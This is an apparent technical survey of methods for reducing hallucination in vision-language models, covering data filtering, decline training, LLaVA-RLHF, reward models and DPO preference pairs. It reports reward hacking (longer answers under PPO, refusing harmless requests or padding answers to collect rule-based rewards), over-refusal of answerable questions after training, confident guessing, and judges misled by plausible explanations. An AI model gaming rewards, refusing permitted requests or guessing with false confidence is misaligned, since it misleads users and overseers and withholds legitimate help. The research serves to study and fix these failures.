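The sum runs over the positions where the demonstration continues, and it is large if the model assigned a high probability to stopping there. The last term uses the end token's probability where the demonstration stops. It lowers the score of an example that ends where the model would have continued, because that example teaches the model to stop. The most harmful examples were removed, and the original LLaVA-7B was trained from the start on the rest.

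| Data removed | Caption length | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Most harmful 10% | 63.7 | 35.4% | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Most harmful 20% | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| Most harmful 30% | 49.2 | 29.4% | 11.7% | 58.0% |
| Random 20% | 68.9 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| Least harmful 20% | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

Removing the worst 20% of training examples cut both hallucination rates by about 23%. Removing examples at random left CHAIRs unchanged but lowered CHAIRi by 2.0 points, more than half of the filter's 3.2. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each row is a single run and the 10% filter had no effect. The most convincing result is in the last row, where removing the examples that best teach stopping nearly doubled the length of the model's captions, although the average length of the training answers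 barely changed.

Neither method improved results on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions. These questions give the model little opportunity to go on too long, so its decision about when to stop explains errors in descriptions but not other errors.

### Demonstrations fitted to the model

If correct details can do harm because the model can't see them, the best demonstrations will differ from model to model. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tried to tailor demonstrations to the model. They turned each human caption into questions, had the model answer each question several times, and edited out details that the model got wrong more than 20% of the time. For example, "three limousines" became "vehicles".

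Human raters judged 66.6% of the claims in LLaVA-7B's captions correct when the model was trained on the original captions and 82.9% when it was trained on the edited ones. The captions also shrank from 109 words to 55, and the share of reference details they conveyed fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. The ratings covered only 20 images per model. On automatic scores, training on the edited captions balanced accuracy and detail better across several thresholds than deleting sentences or asking another model to simplify the captions. Still, losing a third of the detail is a serious drawback for a reader who wants a full description.

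The same reasoning casts doubt on the popular shortcut of having the strongest available model write the answers. Soon after LLaVA, *To See is to Believe* (2023) used GPT-4V, which could see the images, and this removed the most obvious source of error in the early data. But a teacher with better vision also mentions more details that the student cannot see. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA models trained on answers from the much newer Qwen3-VL fell below their original POPE score of 85.87, and fell further as the training data grew. The paper explains that the student learns to guess, an argument that critics of imitation make much more strongly.

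### Results on newer models

Supervised fine-tuning still produces gains on models stronger than LLaVA. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images with small controlled edits. The model's counting score rose by 9.17 points and its POPE score by 1.23, but its fine-grained perception declined slightly. *See Different, Think Better* (2025), which also used altered images, found that POPE gains levelled off as the training set grew towards 2,000 images.

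The best-controlled recent experiment studies a more basic failure, answering a question when the relevant image is missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each question separately with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. The target answer for the last three was to decline. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different parts of this data with all other settings fixed, and GPT-5.5 judged the answers.

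| Training examples | Unsupported answers to blank or wrong images | Refusals on correct images | Accuracy on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| LRV-Instruction, same amount | 73.9% | 1.4% | 54.0% |
| Correct and black images | 61.1% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
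| All four kinds | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Training on good answers to the correct images made the model far worse at noticing that an image was missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues explain this result by the training loss. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If most answers can be guessed from the question, this difference is small and training does little to discourage guessing. For 46% of their questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. The ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training does not determine how the model responds to them.

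The result partly supports the data view, since plain imitation fixed most of the problem once the training data included the right examples. But the model learned narrowly from them. Training on black images eliminated unsupported answers to black images, yet the model still answered 91.6% of questions about wrong images. LRV-Instruction, whose false questions always accompany a real image, did not help at all.

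The full method, which first trains the projector to match questions with their images, lowered the rate of unsupported answers for all ten models tested. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judge counted too many answers as unsupported compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training. Training to notice a missing image did not detectably improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on images that are present. Its score on HallusionBench, which tests for errors about such images, was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

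### Whether negative examples teach a habit of saying no

A model can score well on negative questions by answering "no" more often, without attending more closely to the image. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only on negative examples from LRV-Instruction, it got at least 90% of the negative questions right but only 10% of the positive ones. Training only on positive examples had the opposite effect, with fewer than 10% of the negative questions right. With equal numbers of each, the model got 92% of the positive questions right and more than 80% of the negative ones.

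A balanced mixture does seem to teach more than a preference for one answer. A habit of saying "no" would have lowered accuracy on MME's "yes" questions, but accuracy rose on both the "yes" and the "no" questions. On HallusionBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 92% of the questions where that was right and 85% of those where it was wrong, so its answers barely depended on the truth. For the model trained on LRV-Instruction, the figures were 88% and 53%. The two models have different origins, so the data may not explain the whole difference. On the hardest POPE set, the trained model's accuracy and F1 together imply that it kept too much of the old habit, still saying "yes" to roughly two thirds of the questions about absent objects.

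Refusals are a more serious problem. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, training on all four kinds of image raised refusals on correct images from 1.6% to 22.2%. With the full method, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four runs that differed only in their random seed, which weakens the claim that supervised training is stable. After one run, InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

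Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, found no such drawback. Training three models on 10,000 examples raised their refusal rates on unanswerable questions from between 14% and 35% to between 88% and 95%. None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image, and scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, did not detectably change. But requests for a description are among the easiest to recognise as answerable. Ahmed and colleagues found unwanted refusals on specific questions about X-rays, documents and video frames, where a model has to judge whether the evidence is there. Suresh and colleagues also found that up to 31% of responses after supervised fine-tuning contained both a refusal and an attempted answer, so the models had partly learned the wording of a refusal.

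The refusals do depend on the image. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images, the refusal rate rose from 22% to 75%, which is reasonable when details disappear. The threshold for refusing can also be adjusted after training. When they made the first token of a refusal less likely, one model's refusals on correct images fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while its unsupported answers to blank and wrong images rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

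## The view that a model must learn from its own errors

Cleaning the demonstrations removes false statements from the training data. Some researchers argue that this isn't enough, because true statements can also teach a model to make things up. John Schulman of OpenAI made this argument about text models in a 2023 talk. Sun and colleagues applied it to images later that year, in the study that produced LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF.

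### How a true answer can teach guessing

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out Schulman's reasoning. If a model already knows the answer to a training question, imitation teaches it to connect the question with that knowledge. If it doesn't know, imitation raises the probability of the answer anyway. The model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm, or it may learn a general habit of answering without basis. Whoever writes the demonstrations can't prevent this, because they don't know what the model knows. Sun and colleagues add that annotators also don't know what the model can make out in an image.

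One photograph in DOCCI, a collection of images with long human captions, shows a Las Vegas monorail. The annotator wrote that the lettering on a hotel in the background reads "SAHARA". Suppose the image encoder blurs those letters, and that among the training photographs the model can't distinguish from this one, the sign reads "Sahara" in 40% and a dozen other names in the rest. The supervised loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so the model learns to give "Sahara" a probability of 40%. It learns to give almost no probability to "the sign is too small to read", because every annotator could read the sign. When the encoder blurs the sign in a new photograph, the model therefore names a hotel. If it always picks the likeliest name, it is wrong 60% of the time, and its wrong answers are worded as confidently as the annotators' captions.

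A post on the Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, gives the general form. If h is something the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't, the best imitation is

p(answer | what the model sees) = Σₕ p(answer | h) · p(h | what the model sees)

This is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random from the model's expectations and then answering as if the model had observed it. A reader can't tell from the text of the answer that this happened.

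Scoring the model's own answers can discourage it from guessing. Suppose the right hotel name scores 1 point, a wrong name loses 2, and "I can't read the sign" scores 0. A guess that is right 40% of the time then scores 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 on average, which is worse than admitting ignorance. Guessing becomes worthwhile only when the model is right more than two thirds of the time. Goldberg suggests roughly this kind of reward but warns that it is hard to get right. Rewards also can't reinforce "I can't read the sign" if the model never writes it, so Goldberg proposes teaching the wording through demonstrations first. Either kind of training could still leave the model admitting ignorance too often.

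### Which supervised fine-tuning the argument covers

The argument depends on a gap between what the annotator saw and what the model can see, so it applies to demonstrations from people and stronger models, but much less to demonstrations that a developer has fitted to the model. For example, when a model couldn't read the hotel sign, Yanuka and colleagues' edited caption described it only as text down the side of the building. The benefit varied between models. When the original captions were machine-written, raters found that wrong claims fell from 52.1% to 34.0% for TinyLLaVA but only from 19.0% to 18.4% for PaliGemma.

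Training a model on its own answers can still teach it to guess. If it guesses a hotel's name correctly four times in ten, a filter that keeps correct answers will keep those four guesses, and the model will learn to imitate them. Yanuka and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only details that the model usually got right. The risk depends on how reliably the model can give a detail, not on who wrote the answer.

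The size of the problem also depends on the type of detail. Probes by Veikherman and colleagues indicated that the encoder had usually supplied the evidence when two LLaVA and Qwen models misstated an object's colour, material or shape. For such errors, a correct demonstration can teach the model to use information it already has. Schulman's argument applies better to small lettering, since the encoder may lose the letters altogether.

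Readers of Goldberg's post also objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-authored, had found that text models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than after RLHF. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. The theoretical argument explains how imitation can encourage guessing, but whether reinforcement learning discourages it depends on the reward.

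### LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on 98,000 LLaVA conversations and 122,000 examples (yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions) converted from human-labelled datasets. They held back another 10,000 conversations for human comparisons and 50,000 for reinforcement learning.

The answers in each comparison came from the fine-tuned model, so annotators were judging its own errors. The instructions put honesty before helpfulness and counted expressing uncertainty as part of honesty. In one worked example, both answers described a busy street, but one invented parked vehicles and the other invented a man with an umbrella. The answer with the man was marked as better. Another example, as printed in the paper, marks the first answer as having fewer hallucinations but then explains that only the first answer has any. The labels were cheap, at about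 30 cents per comparison, and some were probably wrong.

The reinforcement learning stage used PPO on the opening questions of the 50,000 conversations and on 22,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions. It made four passes over this data, around 500 training steps, with the penalty for drifting from the starting model set at β = 0.1. Both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-RLHF used a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model took images at 336 by 336 pixels, while the 7-billion-parameter policy took them at 256 by 256, so small details were clearer in the reward model's input.

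The reward model had missed hallucinations in early runs, so Sun and colleagues gave it extra facts as text, a method they call Factually Augmented RLHF. For COCO photographs, the reward model received five human captions along with the image, question and answer, both when it learned from the comparisons and when it scored new answers. If the policy mentioned an umbrella and none of the captions did, the reward model had some evidence that the umbrella was hallucinated. The policy never received the captions.

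They also added two rewards based on fixed rules:

- **Correctness.** On questions with a known answer, a correct choice earned 2 points, and a wrong or irrelevant one earned 0.
- **Length.** An answer lost points in proportion to its length, at a rate four times as high for detailed descriptions as for general questions. A 200-token description lost about 9 points. On reasoning questions the sign was reversed, so longer answers earned slightly more.

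The correctness rule does not provide the incentive Schulman's argument requires. A model that is 40% sure of an answer averages 0.8 points by guessing. Admitting uncertainty scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, if that admission counts as irrelevant.

The table compares the 7-billion-parameter models, all fine-tuned on the enriched data. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates each answer relative to one written by a text-only GPT-4, so a score of 100 means the two were rated equally. MMHal-Bench scores range from 0 to 6.

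| Training | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | None | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| Fact-augmented RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 |

Plain RLHF with the larger reward model added 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, but did not improve the score on MMHal-Bench, the test of hallucination. Only the fact-augmented version improved that score. Sun and colleagues did not test the captions and the rule-based rewards separately, so the improvement may come partly from the length penalty.

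The improvement is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4's grade on MMHal-Bench reflects how informative an answer is as well as whether it contains a hallucination. The share of answers with a hallucination was 67% after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after fact-augmented RLHF for the smaller models, and 55% and 57% for the 13-billion-parameter models. The RLHF models gave better answers on average, but at least as many of their answers contained a hallucination. On POPE, where half the questions call for a "yes", the smaller model's share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, so it had become more reluctant to report objects.

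One pair of answers shows both the intended effect of RLHF and its limits. Asked for the rider's gender in an image of a parked motorcycle with no rider, the supervised model answered "a man". The RLHF model replied that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and did not give enough information, but it then discussed who the rider might be.

### Why plain RLHF made answers longer

Sun and colleagues attribute the flat MMHal-Bench score to reward hacking. During PPO, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers rather than by hallucinating less. The reward model was a modified LLaVA, so it shared many of the policy's visual weaknesses. It could recognise detail and helpfulness from the text alone but needed the image to identify a false claim.

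A reward model that misses most errors can favour longer answers. Suppose an extra sentence gains 0.3 points for added detail, has a 30% chance of being false, and loses 1.5 points if the reward model catches the error. If the reward model catches every error, the sentence changes the score by 0.3 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.15 points on average. If it catches one error in five, the average change is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 1.5 = +0.21. PPO will then reinforce longer answers even though 30% of the added sentences are false. The annotators' instructions may have contributed, since they made helpfulness the tiebreaker and longer answers often seem more helpful.

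More recent models have the same weakness when developers use them as judges. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two answers and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Its accuracy was 59 percentage points higher when the better answer was also the more informative one. Equalising the length of the answers reduced this difference to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, and from 40.6 to 33.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so length explains only part of it.

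One of their examples, in which the question is what a park is called, closely resembles the hotel sign. One answer correctly says the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show the name. Training on such a judge's preferences would teach a model to guess, which the move away from imitation was meant to prevent.

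### Filtering demonstrations with the same reward model

If the reward model can separate good answers from bad ones, a developer could use it to filter the demonstrations and skip reinforcement learning. In preliminary tests, Sun and colleagues used the fact-augmented reward model to remove 70%, 50% or 30% of the LLaVA data, then fine-tuned a model on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were 81.2, 81.5 and 81.8 respectively, compared with 81.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original data. Scores on MMHal-Bench and POPE barely changed.

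They offer two explanations. Filtering gives no negative feedback, so the model never learns to recognise hallucinations in its own output. The reward model may also have been too weak, since earlier successes with filtering used much more capable judges.

The second explanation fits the other evidence better. Yu and colleagues halved MiniGPT-4's object hallucinations by cleaning the LLaVA data, also without negative feedback. But they checked individual claims and edited out the false ones, while Sun and colleagues kept or discarded whole examples, so the ones they kept could still contain false sentences. Sun and colleagues also filtered GPT-4's answers, whereas RLHF used the model's own, so their experiment doesn't isolate the value of negative feedback. A fairer test would use the same reward model to select among the policy's own answers.

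### Reward hacking in newer models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how models exploit a poor reward under controlled conditions. They took four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each with GRPO on questions about images, some harmless and some risky, where the model had to decide whether to answer or refuse. They compared three rewards, all computed by fixed rules:

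- **Outcome only.** This reward depends on the risk label and on whether the answer contains a refusal phrase. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3. Answering a harmless request earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5.
- **Answer-aware.** This reward reduces those amounts and adds points for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- **Evidence-aware.** This reward also gives points for mentioning items from a list of what the image contains, and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

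They describe three kinds of hacking. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless requests because refusal is the safer way to earn points. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects to collect the bonus but doesn't use them, for example by adding to a refusal that the image contains knives. In reward-form hacking, it repeats a high-scoring template whatever the question. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each answer showed hacking. The table gives the share of answers it judged to be hacking on 320 test questions that were either clearly harmless or clearly risky.

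| Model size | Outcome only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The reward partly explains the result in the outcome-only column, because it favors refusing. With the paper's mix of training questions, refusing everything earns an average of 0.12 points, while answering everything loses an average of 0.12. The reward also subtracts 0.01 points per word, so a 100-word answer loses a full point and a short refusal loses much less.

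The judge also scored each answer from 0 to 10 against the one the same model gave before reinforcement learning. Under the outcome-only reward, the 32B model's answers got worse on 54.9% of questions and its average score fell by 0.64 points. Under the answer-aware reward, its average rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its answers were still worse.

Yao and colleagues also measured the share of hacking among only those answers that the training reward scored higher than the earlier model's. In several settings this share exceeded the share among all answers, and they conclude from this that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure alone can't establish that, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier model's answer was also hacking. The drop in quality under the outcome-only reward is more direct evidence.

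Yao and colleagues' most useful finding for work on hallucination is that checking for visual evidence led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward at every model size, though the differences were small, equivalent to between 7 and 11 of the 320 answers. The check only matched words, and mentioning a quarter of the listed items was enough for half the maximum bonus. On questions about charts, they used Qwen3-VL-235B to judge whether an answer's claims matched the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the different results to the reliability of the checker. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks, and the same model both rewarded the chart answers and evaluated them.

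The training algorithm also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other answers lost 1. Hacking reached 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO was more resistant because it rescales rewards within each group, which reduces the effect of an extreme score.

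All these results come from one model family and mostly from questions about safety, with an AI judge in place of people. The rewards were also much cruder than a trained reward model. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the same problem affects any reward that reduces many qualities to one number, because very different answers can get the same score. For example, a caption based on the image and one based on a lucky guess can score the same, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

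### How well reward models detect hallucinations

Trained reward models have improved considerably since 2023. VL-RewardBench, a test made up of difficult cases, has a section where a model must choose the less hallucinated of two answers. Guessing would score 50%. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, report these results:

| Model | Type | Hallucination pairs ranked correctly |
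|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Trained reward model, 7B | 79.8% |
| VL-MDR | Trained reward model, 7B | 75.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Trained reward model, 7B | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | General model | 67.6% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | Trained reward model, 7B | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General model | 21.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the more hallucinated answer nearly four times out of five. Chen and colleagues built VL-MDR from that model by training it on 321,000 preference pairs with the image encoder frozen, so the encoder was evidently not the main obstacle. But even the best model in the table ranks one pair in five wrongly, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards the kinds of answer that the reward model misjudges.

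Benchmark accuracy may also overstate how much these models use the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, point out that in such pairs the answer that matches the image is usually also the more fluent one. They took correct chains of reasoning about images, changed one visual detail in each to make it false, and kept the writing equally fluent. They then measured how often a judge scored the correct version higher. The average rate across four sets of questions, two of which had fewer than 25 questions, was 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 85% for VisualPRM-8B (a small model trained to score reasoning), 65% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ties counted as failures, so Claude's score doesn't prove that it ignored the image.

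Their main result is that a seemingly stricter test, used alone, can lead a developer to reject a usable judge. In this test, a researcher edits the image to make the false claim true and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. A judge can fail because it ignores the image or because it can't make out the edit. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false detail every time with the original images but scored zero with the edited ones.

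A single accuracy figure is also a poor guide to how a reward performs in use. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two small scorers that reached 59.7% and 60.3% on a general benchmark but 72.0% and 78.4% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench. Benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a scorer helped when it picked the best of several sampled answers, which is similar to the filtering that Sun and colleagues tried.

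Plausible explanations are a further problem because they can mislead judges, and a model in training can learn to write them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. On average, the judges rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers. When the same wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, they rejected between 28.6% and 29.9%. On questions designed to provoke hallucinations, a plain explanation cut the rejection rate from 50.9% to 30.0%. Persuasive arguments worked no better than ordinary explanations, and generic filler slightly increased rejections.

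Explanations also reduced how often judges rejected correct answers, from 23.3% to about 12%. Cai and colleagues found that judges became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious weakness for reinforcement learning, because adding an explanation raises the chance of a reward whether or not the model used the image. Two recent models instead rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose slightly from 61.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna's also rose, but from only 28.1%, and explanations made it more lenient on a separate set of questions.

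Telling judges to be careful or to solve the question first gave limited protection that varied from judge to judge. Zou and colleagues had more success by having the judge correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare each original with its corrected version. This improved accuracy by up to 9.8% and reduced the preference for informative answers by up to 17%, so most of that preference remained.

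## Where the preferred and rejected answers come from

DPO needs no reward model, but it does need pairs of answers with one marked as better. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers built these pairs by correcting a model's answers, having an AI model check answers claim by claim, inserting errors into good answers, or ranking answers with automatic scores. Most of them trained LLaVA-1.5-7B or models of similar age, so the scores reported below are mainly of historical interest.

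### Corrected answers

Two long captions often have different faults, so people disagree about which is better. A label on the whole caption also doesn't show where the fault is. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rewrite only the faulty parts. If the model captions the kitchen photograph with "A person stands at the sink by the refrigerator, with a cup and a knife on the counter", the annotator changes "knife" to "bowl". The corrected caption becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.

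The training loss also gives corrected words five times the weight of the others. An answer's score is

( Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + 5 · Σ log p(corrected tokens) ) / ( number unchanged + 5 · number corrected )

If each word counts as one token, the changed word carries 5/22, or 23%, of the weight in this 18-word caption. With equal weights, it would carry 6%.

The RLHF-V data covered 1,400 prompts. The answers had an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Training Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, on this data took under an hour on eight GPUs. On Object HalBench, which asks for detailed descriptions of 300 COCO photographs, the share of descriptions that named an absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. People also checked 146 answers for errors of any kind, and the share with at least one error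 fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

Half of that second improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, without preference data. Muffin reached 65.1% after fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of short human answers to questions about images. But this did not reduce object errors, which were 33.6% before the fine-tuning and 34.3% after. They fell to 21.9% only with the corrections. The extra weight on corrected words changed the result by only three answers, with plain DPO reaching 57.5%.

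The same team fine-tuned a model to imitate a much stronger one, using 1,200 descriptions from GPT-4V. The trained model named about 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. Yu and colleagues read this as support for Schulman's argument that demonstrations beyond a model's abilities teach it to guess. But part of the rise comes from naming more objects. If each object had stayed equally likely to be wrong, the rate would still have risen to roughly 36%.

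GPT-4 can also make the corrections. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents HA-DPO, in which a model described 2,000 images and GPT-4 corrected the false sentences using human notes on regions of each image. The corrected descriptions were in GPT-4's style rather than the smaller model's, so DPO could tell them from the originals without learning anything about the image. Models trained on such pairs began to repeat a single word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-4 reword both answers, which made the styles match and stopped the repetition.

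Training on about 16,000 pairs raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the easiest POPE set from 51.1% to 86.1%. Much of this gain came from answering "yes" less often, since the original model had done so for 98.7% of the questions. In MiniGPT-4's detailed descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it fell from 36.7% to 34.0%.

### Checking separate claims

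AI judges tend to favour the more informative of two answers, even when it is wrong. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, reduced this problem by having the judge check one claim at a time. The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, and a language model splits each answer into separate claims. It then turns each claim into a question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The judge, a vision-language model, answers yes or no. Each answer starts at zero and loses one point for every claim where the judge finds "no" more likely than "yes".

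Suppose two answers both give the wrong time, and the first also invents a man under the clock. They score −2 and −1, so the second becomes the preferred answer. Training on this pair teaches the model not to invent the man, but it doesn't correct the time and may even make the model more likely to give that wrong time.

When the judge checked each claim separately, people agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 66.7% when it gave each answer one overall score. The model trained on the pairs from separate checking named an absent object in 20.6% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the pairs from overall scores.

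The full method ran for four rounds of 4,000 prompts, with new answers in each round. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and the share of its answers in which people found any error fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. The judge was a larger model with 34 billion parameters. But when OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, judged its own answers, its rate on the same benchmark also fell, from 19.4% to 4.5%, so a stronger judge was not essential.

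The score ignores true claims, so an answer with one true claim beats an answer with ten true claims and one false one. To limit the bias towards short answers, RLAIF-V drops pairs with very short preferred answers until the preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. Answers of the same length can still differ in how much they say about the image.

### Errors inserted into good answers

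A developer can also make a rejected answer by adding mistakes to one assumed to be good. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui et al., 2024) describes a method called POVID, which took 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data as the preferred ones and had GPT-4V add plausible mistakes to them. One original answer describes two men in a small boat, one rowing and the other watching a television. In the altered version, the men have fishing poles, a man who was standing is sitting, and both are watching the television. The two answers therefore differ in an object, an attribute and a relation.

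Making pairs this way is cheap, but it has two weaknesses. First, some preferred answers are also wrong, because GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's data without seeing the images. Second, the inserted errors come from GPT-4V and may not be ones LLaVA would make. If LLaVA would never have put fishing poles in the boat, training it to make that error less likely doesn't change what it writes.

Zhou and colleagues addressed the second weakness by adding noise to the image during training and using the model's own most likely next words as additional rejected text. In their example, the photograph shows a knife and a plate. Adding some noise changes the model's most likely word after "knife and" from "plate" to "fork", which reveals an association the model learned from text.

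### Automatic scores

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge with an object detector. Its method, CHAIR-DPO, samples two answers from the model, computes CHAIRi for each using the detector's list of objects, and prefers the answer with the lower score. For example, when the question is what a soccer player is doing with the ball, one answer is that he is passing it to a teammate and the other is that he is sending it towards a bench where the coach is sitting. If the detector finds no bench, the method prefers the first answer, without checking whether he is passing the ball.

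After discarding ties, they had 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They report large reductions in hallucination on AMBER, Object HalBench and a COCO test. All three score descriptions with CHAIR or closely related metrics, so the tests have the same weaknesses as the training signal. When the detector misses an object that is in the image, mentioning that object counts as a hallucination, and training discourages a true statement.

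*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) describes CSR, a method that needs no list of objects. The model builds several answers sentence by sentence. Each sentence gets an initial reward from the model's language decoder, which is then adjusted by a separate score for how well the text matches the image. The answers with the highest and lowest total rewards form the pair, and the process repeats after training. In the soccer example, the bench sentence might get a high initial reward because it is fluent, and the image score would have to lower it. The method therefore depends on whether the image score falls when a sentence fits the image except for one small false detail.

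### Whether a model can learn answers it would not give

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) retested several of these models on AMBER. All four rows below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Descriptions with a false object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 34.7% | 51.6% |
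| POVID | From LLaVA's training data | The same answer with errors added | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| HA-DPO | Corrected and reworded by GPT-4 | Reworded by GPT-4 | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| RLAIF-V | The model's own | The model's own | 16.2% | 50.4% |

Only the method that took both answers from the model itself made a clear difference. The methods also differ in their judges, prompts and number of rounds, so the table alone can't show why. POVID did better on AMBER's yes/no questions. In the RLAIF-V paper's retest, its F1 was 87.4, compared with 77.7 for the original model and 84.5 for RLAIF-V. Training on contrasts between true and false statements may help a model judge statements it is given without changing what it writes on its own. The score would also rise if the model answered "no" more often.

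Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with the mathematics of DPO. DPO's optimal policy only reweights the reference model's answers, and the KL penalty grows without limit if the trained model keeps giving an answer whose probability under the reference model approaches zero. They conclude that DPO can never teach a preferred answer that the reference model almost never gives. They use "on-policy" more loosely than usual, to mean any answer whose probability under the reference model is above some small threshold, whoever wrote it.

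A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so "never" is too strong. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 1.4 can offset one answer being a million times less likely than another. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with that lead wins four comparisons in five. The optimum can therefore favour quite rare answers if people reliably prefer them.

The second part of the argument, about the training steps, is more persuasive. DPO scales each step by a weight that falls as the margin between the two answers grows. Suppose a corrected answer has a log-probability of −100 and the model's usual answers about −40. If training raises the corrected answer to −70, the margin grows by 3 and the weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.05. Learning has nearly stopped, even though the corrected answer is still ten trillion times less likely than the usual ones.

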